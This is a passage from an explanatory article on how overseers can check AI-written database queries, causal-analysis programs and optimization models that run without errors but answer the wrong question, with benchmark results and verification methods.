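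The rankings before and after correction had a Spearman correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The new order is uncertain because, with 100 questions, each one counts for a percentage point. But the systems' ranking on the uncorrected sample was similar to their ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the corrections caused much of the reshuffling.

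Zhou and colleagues calculated how large a lead on BIRD must be to indicate that one system is better than another. Correcting one of N questions can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/N. If e questions need correcting, and the corrections are independent and don't favour either system on average, the standard deviation of the total change is at most 2√e/N. With e = 564 and N = 1,534, that is 3.1 percentage points. A system would need a lead of 5.1 points for 95% confidence that it is better, and the top system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much. This bound is cautious, because similar systems would tend to gain or lose on the same questions.

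### Agreement and shared readings

The reference answers also came from queries that ran without errors. When a system's query returns the reference answer, it has produced the same result as the reference query on one database. This is usually because the system and the annotator interpreted the question the same way, but the person who asked it may have meant something else.

A system can even learn the annotators' mistakes. Jin and colleagues list nine BIRD questions with an inaccurate age calculation that subtracts the year of birth from the current year. This method counts a patient born in December 2000 as 26 from January 1, 2026. Wang and colleagues' system includes an instruction to calculate ages the same way. The instruction probably helps its score on BIRD, but a hospital using the system would get the wrong age for many patients.

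Agreement among several programs is stronger evidence of correctness if their mistakes are independent. Zhou and colleagues had four language models write queries for each question and used their disagreements with the reference answer to find errors. Purely as an illustration, they calculate that if each model were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all four being wrong and agreeing would be at most 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. Their system, which also used other signals, detected 127 of the 134 SQL errors but only four of the seven data inconsistencies, because all four models queried the same flawed data.

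It can also be hard to tell whether a corrected benchmark is more accurate or just closer to one team's interpretation of the questions. On the 412 examples that Wang and colleagues corrected, their own system's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, while a competitor's rose only from 42% to 44%. The scores alone don't show whether the competitor had learned more of BIRD's mistakes or the corrected answers follow the interpretations of Wang's team.

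### When the question has more than one reading

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that nobody has written reference queries for the questions users ask in practice. An overseer therefore has to judge directly whether a query matches what the user asked.

Sometimes only one reading of a question is defensible. The bookshop owner didn't want to count an order twice, so anyone who understands joins can reject 250 without asking. A BIRD question about how many male patients with Behçet's disease met certain conditions is less clear. One query counts patients and another, which leaves out `DISTINCT`, counts examinations. Both return 2 on the test database. Leaving out `DISTINCT` is a mistake in some questions, but Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries reasonable here, since a hospital might want to know either how many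 people were affected or how much work they created.

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of ambiguous questions about real databases. For example, the number of GitHub issues "opened in 2025" may or may not include old issues reopened that year, and total sales revenue depends on how the query treats refunds. The paper distinguishes these ambiguities from general conventions, such as whether to round numbers or list ties, which an organisation can settle once for all its queries.

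OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote a correct query for 74.6% of the tasks when the researchers supplied the intended reading, and for 51.8% when it had to identify the ambiguities and ask a simulated user about them. It found every ambiguity and every valid reading in only 41% of the tasks. Models also invented ambiguities where the wording was clear, which wastes the user's time.

Hu and colleagues recommend showing the user a multiple-choice question for each ambiguous phrase, along with the resulting queries and their outputs. This is easier than asking people to describe what they meant, since they may not have noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Another option is to return several answers in one table, such as revenue before and after refunds.

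A system could also skip asking the user which reading they meant whenever all the readings give the same answer, but this is risky when data is incomplete. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a shop with completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's `SUM` ignores missing values, so the total is $100 whether or not the user wants to include pending orders. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them.

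One system runs each candidate query on several possible corrections of the data. It asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone would change the answer, and it stops asking once every remaining possibility gives the same result. In simulated sales tasks, returning the result of a single run gave a wrong answer in 580 of 1,920 cases. The system answered all of them correctly, with fewer than one question per case on average. Its answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the possibilities it considers include the intended reading and the true data.

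Liang and colleagues also tested pairs of reference queries for ambiguous questions by swapping two values in one column of the database. In 424 of 1,206 pairs, the queries gave the same answer before the swap and different answers after it. The choice between two queries that give the same answer matters for a report that runs the same query every month, but not for someone who wants a single figure from complete and accurate data.

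A database may also lack the information the user is asking about. Hu and colleagues treat "New York" as unambiguous if the database has a column for cities but none for states. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs answerable questions, but a user who meant the state would get a figure for the city, with no error message.

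## Causal analyses that run and estimate the wrong quantity

A company's database can contain its sales after a price cut, but not what those sales would have been without the cut. Anyone who wants to know the cut's effect has to estimate the missing figure from other data, such as the sales of shops that kept the old price. Different methods of estimating it can give different answers.

### Estimands

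An estimand is the quantity that an analysis is meant to find. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes it from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number).

Suppose some patients in a drug trial start taking a second medicine halfway through. Researchers might want to know how patients fare when doctors can add the second medicine as needed, or how they would have fared if nobody had taken it. These are different estimands that may need different calculations on the same data, and a program for either could run without an error.

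*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in a sociology journal, argues that researchers should define the estimand in terms "that exist outside of any statistical model". Otherwise the definition can become circular. If the estimand is just "the coefficient on treatment in this regression", any run of the regression that finishes without errors estimates it, whether or not the coefficient answers the intended question. A well-defined estimand states that question precisely, and the research design is part of the problem model.

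### Four research designs

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, tested how often programs written by language models recover the right estimate. Their benchmark covers four designs that economists use when they can't run an experiment:

- Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. If weekly sales rose by 12 in shops that cut their prices and by 5 in shops that didn't, the estimated effect is 7. This assumes that sales in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
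- An event study measures how far a company's share returns after an announcement depart from what the movement of the whole market would predict.
- Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff. If students who score at least 50 on a test get a scholarship, those who scored 49 and 50 are probably similar in other ways. A jump in later earnings at the cutoff is then an estimate of the scholarship's effect on students near it.
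- The instrumental-variables method uses something that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example of the last design. A campaign mailed letters to randomly chosen households before an election in November 2007, and the question is whether voting in that election made people more likely to vote in a primary the following January.

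Suppose the letters raised turnout from 40% to 45% in November and from 30% to 31% in January. If the letters affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, the effect of voting in November on January turnout is 1 divided by 5, or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to people who voted in November because of the letters.

A program could also print 5, the letters' effect on November turnout, or 1, their effect on January turnout. Both are valid estimates of the letters' effects, but neither is the effect of voting. Zhang and colleagues list both kinds of estimate among those that models commonly report instead of the right one.

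### Four layers and a scoring rule

Zhang and colleagues score four layers of an analysis separately. The first, method recognition, is whether the analysis names the right kind of design. The second, design specification, is whether it gets details such as the estimand, comparison group and variables right. The third is whether the program runs, and the fourth is whether it recovers the reference estimate. Their central claim is that passing one layer doesn't guarantee passing the next.

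They tested the last two layers on 100 synthetic scenarios: 30 for difference-in-differences, 24 each for event studies and instrumental variables, and 22 for regression discontinuity. Each dataset came from a random-number generator with a fixed seed, so anyone can recreate it. A model received the research question, a description of the data and a preview of the file, then had one attempt to write a program in the statistical language R.

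A program passed the third layer if it finished within 60 seconds with exit status 0. To pass the fourth, its estimate also had to satisfy this rule:

> |model's estimate − reference estimate| / |reference estimate| ≤ 0.5

If the reference estimate is 2, anything from 1 to 3 counts as correct. The reference is the result of a standard analysis of the same dataset, not the effect the researchers built into it. Random noise can move the estimate from even a perfect analysis away from the built-in effect, and the reference differed from that effect by at least 10% in 58 of the 100 scenarios.

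### Executed but wrong as a measured rate

Seven models made 700 attempts, and 426 of the programs ran. Of these, 66 (15.5%, 95% confidence interval 12.1–19.2%) were wrong. Forty of those gave an estimate outside the tolerance, and 26 gave no treatment effect that the scorer could identify.

The 26 were not strictly clean runs, because their output did not have the expected form, but a system that checks only the exit status would still accept them. Without them, the share is 40 of 400, or 10%.

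The executed-but-wrong share of the 426 rises to 27.2% if the tolerance is 10% instead of 50%, and is still 14.1% if the tolerance is 100%. Of the 40 bad estimates, 34 differed from the reference by more than 100% of the reference value.

The rate also depends on choices that the researchers made after collecting most of the programs. At first, they compared estimates with the built-in effects and used simple text matching to find each estimate in the output. They then changed the reference, the extraction method and the rules for event studies, and the rate fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. The final version seems fairer, which means the first figure greatly overstated the problem. In the 42 scenarios where the reference and the built-in effect nearly agree, the rate is 14.9%.

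In the final version, another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each program and its output to find the estimate. A human annotator checked 50 cases without seeing the model's answers and found an estimate to compare in 44. Although the sample contained unusually many difficult cases, the annotator's and the model's estimates led to the same pass or fail decision in 39 of the 44. All five disagreements involved event studies, where a program may report the total return over several days instead of the return per day. Without event studies, the executed-but-wrong share is 15.9%, so extraction errors probably don't explain much of it.

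### What a clean run is worth as evidence

An overseer who doesn't know which model wrote a program from this test should put its chance of being correct at 51% (360 in 700) before running it. If the program exits with status 0, that chance rises to 85% (360 in 426).

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Every correct program ran, because the benchmark counts a program as correct only if it runs. Of the 340 incorrect attempts, 66 also ran.

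> likelihood ratio = (360/360) / (66/340) ≈ 5.2

Multiplying the odds before the run, 360:340 or about 1.06 to 1, by this ratio gives odds after the run of about 5.5 to 1, a probability of 85%. If the overseer also rejects the 26 programs with no identifiable estimate, the ratio rises to 8.5 and the probability to 90%.

That is much better evidence than the model's written conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to classify each response as describing a positive or a negative effect. The direction was right in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The models' stated confidence also did little to distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. For six of the seven models, average confidence differed by no more than 7.5 percentage points between the two groups.

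The pooled figure of 85% would badly mislead someone using Kimi (here the older model moonshot-v1-128k). Of Kimi's 100 programs, 45 ran and 10 were correct, so a clean run raised the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 22%. All 10 correct programs ran, but so did 35 of the 90 incorrect ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

Applying the pooled ratio of 5.2 to Kimi's own starting point of 10% would give 36%. That is closer to the true figure than 85% but still too high, because Kimi differed from the other models both in how often it was right and in how often its mistakes caused an error. The table gives the same calculation for each model, with 100 attempts each.

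| Model | Ran | Correct | Correct if it ran | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 94% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 95% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 79% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 98% | 50 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 92% | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 100% | No finite value |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 22% | 2.6 |
| All seven | 426 | 360 | 85% | 5.2 |

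The individual ratios are rough. Claude Sonnet 4's value of 50 is based on a single wrong program that ran, and a second such program would have cut it by about half.

Still, the table shows that a clean run can be weak evidence even when the model is good. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, but half of its 12 failures ran without an error, so a clean run raised the chance of a correct answer only from 88% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 failed far more often, but nearly all its failures were programs that stopped with an error. As models get better at writing code that runs, the exit status will probably reveal fewer of their remaining mistakes.

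Zhang and colleagues later tested three open-weight models. Qwen3-235B was correct in 34 of its 35 clean runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54 of 59, and Llama 3.3 70B in 20 of 41.

The test setup also affects these numbers. The test capped responses at 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and 55 of Gemini's 100 responses hit that limit. Most of those 55 contained no code. Across all seven models, 44 responses had none. Leaving out these 44 lowers the pooled likelihood ratio to 4.5, because they were failures anyone would have noticed, but the chance that a program is correct if it runs stays at 85%.

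Missing software had a similar effect. When the researchers first ran Qwen3's programs, several common R packages weren't installed, and only 17 programs ran. After they installed the packages, another 18 ran, and all 18 were correct. So a crash doesn't necessarily mean the analysis was wrong.

The error rate also varied with the programming language. In a smaller test, Opus, GPT-5 and o3 attempted 30 of the scenarios in Python as well as R. Of the programs that ran, 14 of 58 were wrong in Python, compared with 1 of 60 in R. An overseer would need separate error rates for each model, kind of task and setup, and few people have them.

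### The same wrong number from two vendors

Before building the full benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on four tasks. All nine programs ran on the regression-discontinuity task, but only six recovered the reference estimate of 1.428. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both returned 5.075, more than three and a half times the reference value.

Both programs called `rdrobust`, a standard R function for this design. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that the function can select a bandwidth, which is a distance from the cutoff, and then estimate the jump from the observations within it. Both programs ran it on a truncated range of the data, which left only about 21 effective observations.

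Using only observations close to the cutoff makes them more comparable, but an estimate from few observations has a high variance, according to *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023), so chance can move it a long way. With 21 observations, the function can still return an ordinary-looking number.

Zhang and colleagues write that only a comparison with the reference estimate exposed the error. A careful reader might have suspected a problem sooner, because the function's standard summary includes the number of observations on each side of the cutoff. But a script can print the estimate without the summary, and the reader would still have to know that 21 was too few.

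An overseer who compared the two models' answers would have gained false confidence, because the models' mistakes were not independent even though the models came from different vendors.

### Replacing the design

In a larger study, the researchers tested how much the choice of design contributes to these failures. For each of 23 published papers, they built synthetic datasets with the same structure as the paper's data. A model read a description of the research and committed to a design before learning anything about the synthetic data. In a new session, it received its own design and a description of the data's columns, and wrote a Python script that was then run on 20 datasets.

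The scoring was stricter than in the first test. The estimate had to be within half a standard error of the reference, where the standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. The script's standard error also had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference standard error.

In a pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol, a script correctly implemented an unsuitable design. The task was based on Melissa Dell's study of the mita, a system of forced labour in colonial Peru. The model's design differed from the reference design in four important respects, including the variable that determined which side of the cutoff a place was on. The script ran on all 20 datasets, but its estimate was wrong on every one, positive in some and negative in others.

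In another pilot task, the model's analysis required at least 120 days of share returns from before an event, but the data covered only 60 trading days per company. The model had written a check for this into the script, so the script stopped with an error. The benchmark counted this as a failure to run, though the error would have been much more useful to a user than a number from an improvised substitute.

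In the main study, nine models using their own designs recovered the reference result on 15.0% of the datasets. The researchers then repeated the coding step with the reference design instead of the model's own, and added instructions about units, which rows to include and how to calculate the standard error. Recovery rose to 51.5%, an increase of 36.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26.8–46.9).

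The models, datasets and scoring were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the new design and instructions together. This comparison can't separate their effects. Nobody had told the models which conventions to follow the first time, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable choices that differed from the reference. The stricter rule about standard errors can't account for most of the gain, because recovery of the estimate alone rose from 21.1% to 53.6%.

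In one pilot task, the model and the reference used different units. The model estimated an effect per $1,000, as it had said it would, and its estimates and standard errors differed from the reference values by a factor of about 1,055. The researchers attributed the mismatch to their own ambiguous instructions and excluded the result. A decision-maker who assumed the wrong unit would be off by the same factor.

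AI agents from the Claude family built the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the study did best when following them. Without those two models, recovery still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. Recovery also rose on six papers added later, from 6.1% to 24.1%. But on the last two papers, for which the researchers had fixed all the conventions in advance, only the Claude models improved. They may have been better at the task, or they may have shared habits with the agents that built the designs.

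Most of the remaining 48.5% were scripts that didn't run, rather than wrong answers. The reported figures imply that scripts ran on about 42% of the datasets with the models' own designs and about 55% with the reference designs. Among the scripts that ran, the share with the right result rose from about 35% to about 93%. In this study, a clean run was good evidence of a right result only when somebody had already supplied the design and conventions.

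Models were less successful at repairing wrong analyses than broken programs. The researchers gave models one more attempt at each failed script, telling them either what error had occurred or that the results were outside the accepted range. The new script succeeded on at least one dataset in 22.9% of cases where the old one had never run, compared with 7.1% where it had run but never given the right result. Outside a benchmark, a model whose script ran but gave wrong results wouldn't even get that message, because nobody has a reference estimate to compare with.

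### More than one defensible analysis

Each CausalVerify task has one reference analysis, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is the only defensible one. Even a sound reference can conflict with another sound analysis, which is a different problem from a database reference query being wrong.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of stock-market data and six questions. To answer the question about trading volume, some agents measured the number of shares traded and others their value in dollars. That choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. A benchmark with one reference answer might have marked one group wrong, although both measures are reasonable.

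Defining the estimand more precisely would settle that disagreement, but not all such disagreements. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, specified the estimand in advance and still got conflicting answers. In one task, AI agents estimated whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their political ideology less closely. Even among analyses that passed a check by another AI system, some found a positive relationship and others a negative one. The agents differed in which other variables they included and how they combined survey years.

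So on real data, an estimate far from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. This is less of a problem for the 100 synthetic scenarios, which are simple examples of each design, and the 50% tolerance leaves room for reasonable differences.

An unsuitable design can also produce an acceptable estimate. Sawarni and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 174 questions about real datasets. It named the right kind of design for 81.0% of them but got every part of the specification right for only 37.9%. Even so, 83.3% of its estimates fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

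Some of the specification errors were only wrong labels for the estimand, but others were more serious. In 24 questions about home visits to infants, the model treated the data as a randomised experiment and planned no adjustment for differences between the families, although the visits were not described as random. The median error in the estimate was only 4% across the group of 40 questions that included these 24. The same mistake could cause a much larger error in a dataset where the treated and untreated families differed more.

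CausalVerify could overstate or understate how reliable clean runs are in ordinary use. The benchmark supplies the research question and suitable data, so it leaves out mistakes in choosing either one, which could also go unnoticed in a clean run. But it also gives the model a single attempt with no chance to look at the results, which is a harsh test. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed analysis plan and supporting tools, and the model recovered the true effect in nine out of ten synthetic datasets.

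## Optimization programs that report an optimum for the wrong problem

Many questions call for the best choice rather than an estimate, such as the cheapest delivery routes or the most profitable mix of products. A language model can write such a question as an optimization problem and pass it to a solver. If the solver returns the status OPTIMAL, a reader can take that to mean the plan is right.

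An optimization problem consists of variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize) and constraints (the limits a plan must stay within). A plan that satisfies every constraint is called feasible.

Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns $30 and takes two hours of work, and a chair earns $20 and takes one. The workshop has 100 hours of labour, 40 tabletops, and 80 shipping crates that each hold one item. With x tables and y chairs, the problem is:

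```
maximize    30x + 20y
subject to  2x + y <= 100   (hours)
             x + y <=  80   (crates)
             x     <=  40   (tabletops)
             x, y  >=   0
```

The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, for a profit of $1,800. Multiplying the hours limit and the crate limit by ten and adding them gives 30x + 20y ≤ 1,800, which proves that no plan within both limits can earn more. Solvers find multipliers like these for linear problems as they search for the best plan.

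OPTIMAL means that the solver found a feasible plan and that no other feasible plan is better, within a small tolerance. The tolerance covers rounding, and if the variables must be whole numbers, the solver may also stop once it has shown that any possible improvement is within a set margin. An OPTIMAL result is much stronger evidence than an exit status of 0, but it applies only to the problem as the program states it.

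### Missing constraints

The table shows what happens if the program leaves out one of the workshop's limits, at current prices and at a higher price for tables.

| Program | Optimum at $30 a table | Optimum at $50 a table |
|---|---|---|
| All limits | $1,800 (20 tables, 60 chairs) | $2,400 (40 tables, 20 chairs) |
| No crate limit | $2,000 (100 chairs) | $2,400 (40 tables, 20 chairs) |
| No tabletop limit | $1,800 (20 tables, 60 chairs) | $2,500 (50 tables) |

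The solver would report OPTIMAL in all six cases. Without the crate limit, the program returns a plan with 100 chairs, although the workshop can ship only 80. Without the tabletop limit, it still returns the right plan at current prices, because that plan uses only 20 tabletops. Omitting the tabletop limit changes the answer only if the profit on a table rises above $40. At $50 a table, omitting the crate limit makes no difference.

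Benchmarks usually check an optimization program by comparing its optimal value with a reference answer, which can miss errors like these. In *ORSMT*, a paper about a system for checking optimization programs, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted constraints from correct formulations. The deletion changed which plans were feasible in 2,619 cases, and comparing optimal values missed 53.5% of them. These errors were artificial, and language models' own omissions may be easier or harder to detect. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), cites an evaluation showing that a program can reach the correct optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

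### How often the reported optimum is wrong

Li, Huang and colleagues introduced EfficientOpt, a benchmark of 561 optimization problems, in *Right Answers, Costly Models* (September 2026). They asked 11 language models to write a program for each problem, then ran the programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. A program counted as correct if the solver reported OPTIMAL and the value matched the reference to about one part in a million.

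Of the 6,171 attempts, 4,602 ended with OPTIMAL. Of those, 4,264 (69.1% of all attempts) were correct and 338 had the wrong value. The table shows four of the models and the total.

| Model | OPTIMAL | Correct | OPTIMAL but wrong | Wrong share of OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 522 | 512 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 442 | 36 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 447 | 23 | 4.9% |
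| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 313 | 56 | 15.2% |
| All 11 models | 4,602 | 4,264 | 338 | 7.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced more OPTIMAL results than GPT-5.5 but fewer correct answers, so counting OPTIMAL results would rank the two models in the wrong order. The share of wrong formulations may be higher than 7.3%, since some of the 4,264 "correct" programs could lack a constraint that didn't affect the optimum.

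Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap in *ReLoop*. They wrote 190 problems about a retailer that has to decide what to order and when. Each typically has 10 to 30 interacting constraints. For example, a short shelf life may call for later orders, while a slow supplier calls for earlier ones.

The solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of the programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only one of the 190 programs (0.5%) had the right optimal value. Seven did if values within 1% of the reference are counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 got the right value more often, in 22.6% of its programs, although only 72.1% were feasible.

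One mistake the paper warns about is omitting the constraint that the shop has no old stock on the first day. The solver can then use an unlimited supply of old stock at no cost, and it reports a total cost close to zero.

Some of the other failures may be more defensible. For instance, the reference solution charges no storage cost for goods that expire the same night, and a program that did charge for them would get a different optimum. Either choice could be reasonable unless the problem text specifies which to use.

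These problems are also unusually hard. On MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing benchmark with shorter problems, 93.6% of DeepSeek's programs ran and 60.1% were correct.

### Why error messages don't fix the formulation

Returning a solver's errors to the language model for repair can work well when a program crashes or when its constraints contradict each other. In the second case, the solver can identify a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the model can look for the mistake among them.

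A missing constraint doesn't produce that kind of message. Removing a constraint can only add feasible plans, so it can't make a solvable problem infeasible. The omission may leave the objective with no upper limit, which solvers do report, but the workshop's remaining limits always prevent that. A constraint that is too strict is more likely to cause an error, because it can rule out every plan.

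Zhang and colleagues found this difference in practice when they compared programs with the mathematical formulations that the same language model had written for the same problems. Of the programs that allowed plans the formulation ruled out, 98% (1,090 of 1,109) passed a check for execution errors. Of those that ruled out plans the formulation allowed, 86% (1,056 of 1,228) passed. Some programs belong to both groups.

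Peran and colleagues report that error feedback addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The share depends on the benchmark. In EfficientOpt, 1,569 of the 1,907 failures ended without an OPTIMAL result, so most of them would have given a repair loop a signal that something was wrong.

A program that runs after a repair can still be wrong. When Lian and colleagues asked DeepSeek to reason through each retail problem in stages, 101 of its 190 programs produced a feasible plan. After feedback on errors, 185 did, but the number of correct programs rose from 7 to just 11. For Claude Opus 4.6, the number that ran rose from 178 to 189, while the number of correct programs stayed at 59.

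Other methods look for mistakes that raise no error. *SAC-Opt* reconstructs parts of the problem from the code, compares them with the original description, and corrects the parts that don't match. This raised average accuracy by 7.7% across seven datasets. *VeriSimpl* uses the solver to create simplified cases for checking whether a formulation does what the user intended.

### What further runs can add

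Rerunning the workshop program on the same numbers should give the same answer. A different answer would point to a problem in the execution environment, but getting the same answer would not reveal the missing crate limit.

Running several separately written programs for the same question can help more if their mistakes differ. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight candidates for each problem in a standard set. Choosing the most common answer gave 39.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a single candidate. At least one of the eight was right on 50.6% of the problems, so the most common answer was often wrong even when a candidate had the correct one.

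Running a program on different data can reveal more about it. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that two formulations can have the same optimum on one set of data and different optima on another, as in the example with two prices for tables. But without a reference program to run on the new data, an overseer needs another way to tell whether the new result is right.

Lian and colleagues' system checks optimization programs for missing constraints. A language model lists the constraints in the problem description and finds the number that controls each one. The system then makes that number extreme, for instance by cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value, and reruns the program. If the optimum changes by less than 5%, the constraint is probably missing and the system attempts a repair. A change of 5% to 30% counts as uncertain. If the optimum changes by more than 30%,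 or no feasible plan remains, the program passes.

This test would detect the missing crate limit. If the limit is cut from 80 crates to 0.08, a correct program would report a profit of only about $2, but a program without the limit would still report $2,000.

The test can also flag a correct program. Suppose tables earned $21 instead of $30. The best plan would still be 20 tables and 60 chairs, for $1,620. With almost no tabletops, the workshop could make about 80 chairs and earn $1,600. The optimum changes by only 1.2%, so the test would wrongly indicate that the tabletop limit is missing from the program.

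The repair step can also undo a correct repair. To prevent harmful changes, the system reverses any repair that shifts the optimum by more than 4%. Restoring the crate limit would lower the workshop's reported profit from $2,000 to $1,800, a change of 10%, so the system would keep the wrong program, though it would still report the warning. On the retail problems, perturbation tests didn't increase the number of correct programs for either Claude or DeepSeek under the strict scoring rule. On MAMO-ComplexLP, they raised Claude's share of correct programs by 4.4 percentage points, correcting 11 programs and breaking two.

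### Tests that can refute a program

In July 2026, Li and Hai replaced the 5% threshold with tests that every correct program must pass. Each number in a problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and that role determines how the optimum can change when the number does. The tests change the numbers, solve the problem again and check whether the optimum changed in a way their roles allow.

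Some tests check whether the result changes in the right direction when an input changes. If the workshop gets more hours, every old plan is still feasible and some new ones may be too, so the best profit can't fall. Suppose a program reversed the hours limit and required at least 100 hours of work. It would report OPTIMAL at $2,000, for 40 tables and 40 chairs. If the tester doubled the hours to 200, the program would find no feasible plan, because 40 tabletops and 80 crates allow at most 120 hours of work. Extra hours can't make a feasible plan infeasible, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing that the right answer is $1,800.

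Another test is to set an activity's cost so high that no sensible plan would include it. In a cost-minimization problem, the optimum should then equal the optimum with that activity fixed at zero, provided a feasible plan without it exists. A program that left the activity's cost out of the objective may keep using it, and the two values will then differ.

The most useful test for missing constraints sets a capacity to zero. Suppose the workshop has also promised a customer ten chairs. With no crates, it can't deliver them, so a correct program must report that the problem is infeasible. A program without the crate limit would still report $2,000. But the tester has to know in advance that the correct result is infeasibility, which in the battery comes from a reference formulation.

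Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty versions of 326 correct formulations, each with one introduced error. The table shows the share of programs that the battery flagged, with and without a reference formulation. The last column gives the results of their reimplementation of the 5% threshold test.

| Error | Battery with reference | Battery without reference | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct program) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
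| Maximizes instead of minimizes, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Limit fixed in the code, so new data has no effect | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
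| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The threshold test detected more errors but also flagged more than half of the correct programs, so its warnings are weak evidence. Li and Hai prove that no threshold can avoid false alarms in general. For any threshold above zero, some correct programs have a capacity that hardly matters, and the test will flag them.

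The battery can also find errors that a benchmark would miss. Of the faulty programs, 1,321 gave the correct optimal value despite having an error that the battery can in principle detect. The battery flagged 40.4% of these.

A program that passes may still be wrong, and the paper proves that the battery can't detect certain errors at all. For example, doubling every profit in the workshop doubles the optimum but doesn't change which plan is best. Li and Hai call this error harmless for that reason. It is harmless to someone deciding what to make, but someone who wants to know how much they will earn would get twice the right figure.

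The battery also can't detect an extra constraint that affects none of its test cases. And if a program multiplies one number by ten, most tests will still pass, because the optimum still moves in the right direction. An exchange test can sometimes catch this error. If two suppliers play the same role in a problem, swapping all of their numbers only changes their names, so the optimum should stay the same. It will usually change if the program misreads one supplier's price.

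Missing constraints are the most important gap in practice, because users who ask a language model to write a program rarely have a reference formulation. Without one, the battery must use the program itself to determine which changes should make the problem infeasible, so it can't test for a constraint the program omits. The detection rate for these omissions therefore falls from 42.9% to zero.

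The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on knowing each number's role, which in ordinary use a language model has to work out from the problem text. In one test, the battery flagged 155 of 562 Qwen2.5-7B programs that had the right optimal value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and found real defects in about 23%. The other flags came from mistakes about the numbers' roles, such as treating the hours needed for one table as a total requirement. A more cautious version, which skips a test if the program uses the number in a way that doesn't fit its supposed role, cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also lowered the share of wrong programs detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

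A language model can also review the formulation. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct programs, DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 91.7% of the faulty ones and 20.0% of the correct ones. The battery with a reference flagged 47.7% of the faulty programs and none of the correct ones. Many of the model's false alarms were about quantities not being restricted to whole numbers, when the reference formulation didn't require that. Li and Hai suggest using both methods and treating only the battery's flags as proof.

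### Checking all plans at once

A finite number of runs can miss a difference between two formulations. If both are available, an SMT solver can search for a difference directly, as with database queries. This kind of solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. It can search for a plan that obeys the program's constraints but violates the written mathematics, and then for the reverse. For the workshop program without a tabletop limit, it could return 50 tables and no chairs. That plan reveals the omission whatever the prices are, even when both versions have the same optimum.

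ORSMT, published in October 2026, uses this method to compare a language model's program with the mathematics that the same model wrote. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model family. The method proved that the two matched in 7,867 cases and differed in 1,905. In the rest, the program or the mathematics was missing or unusable, or the check reached no decision.

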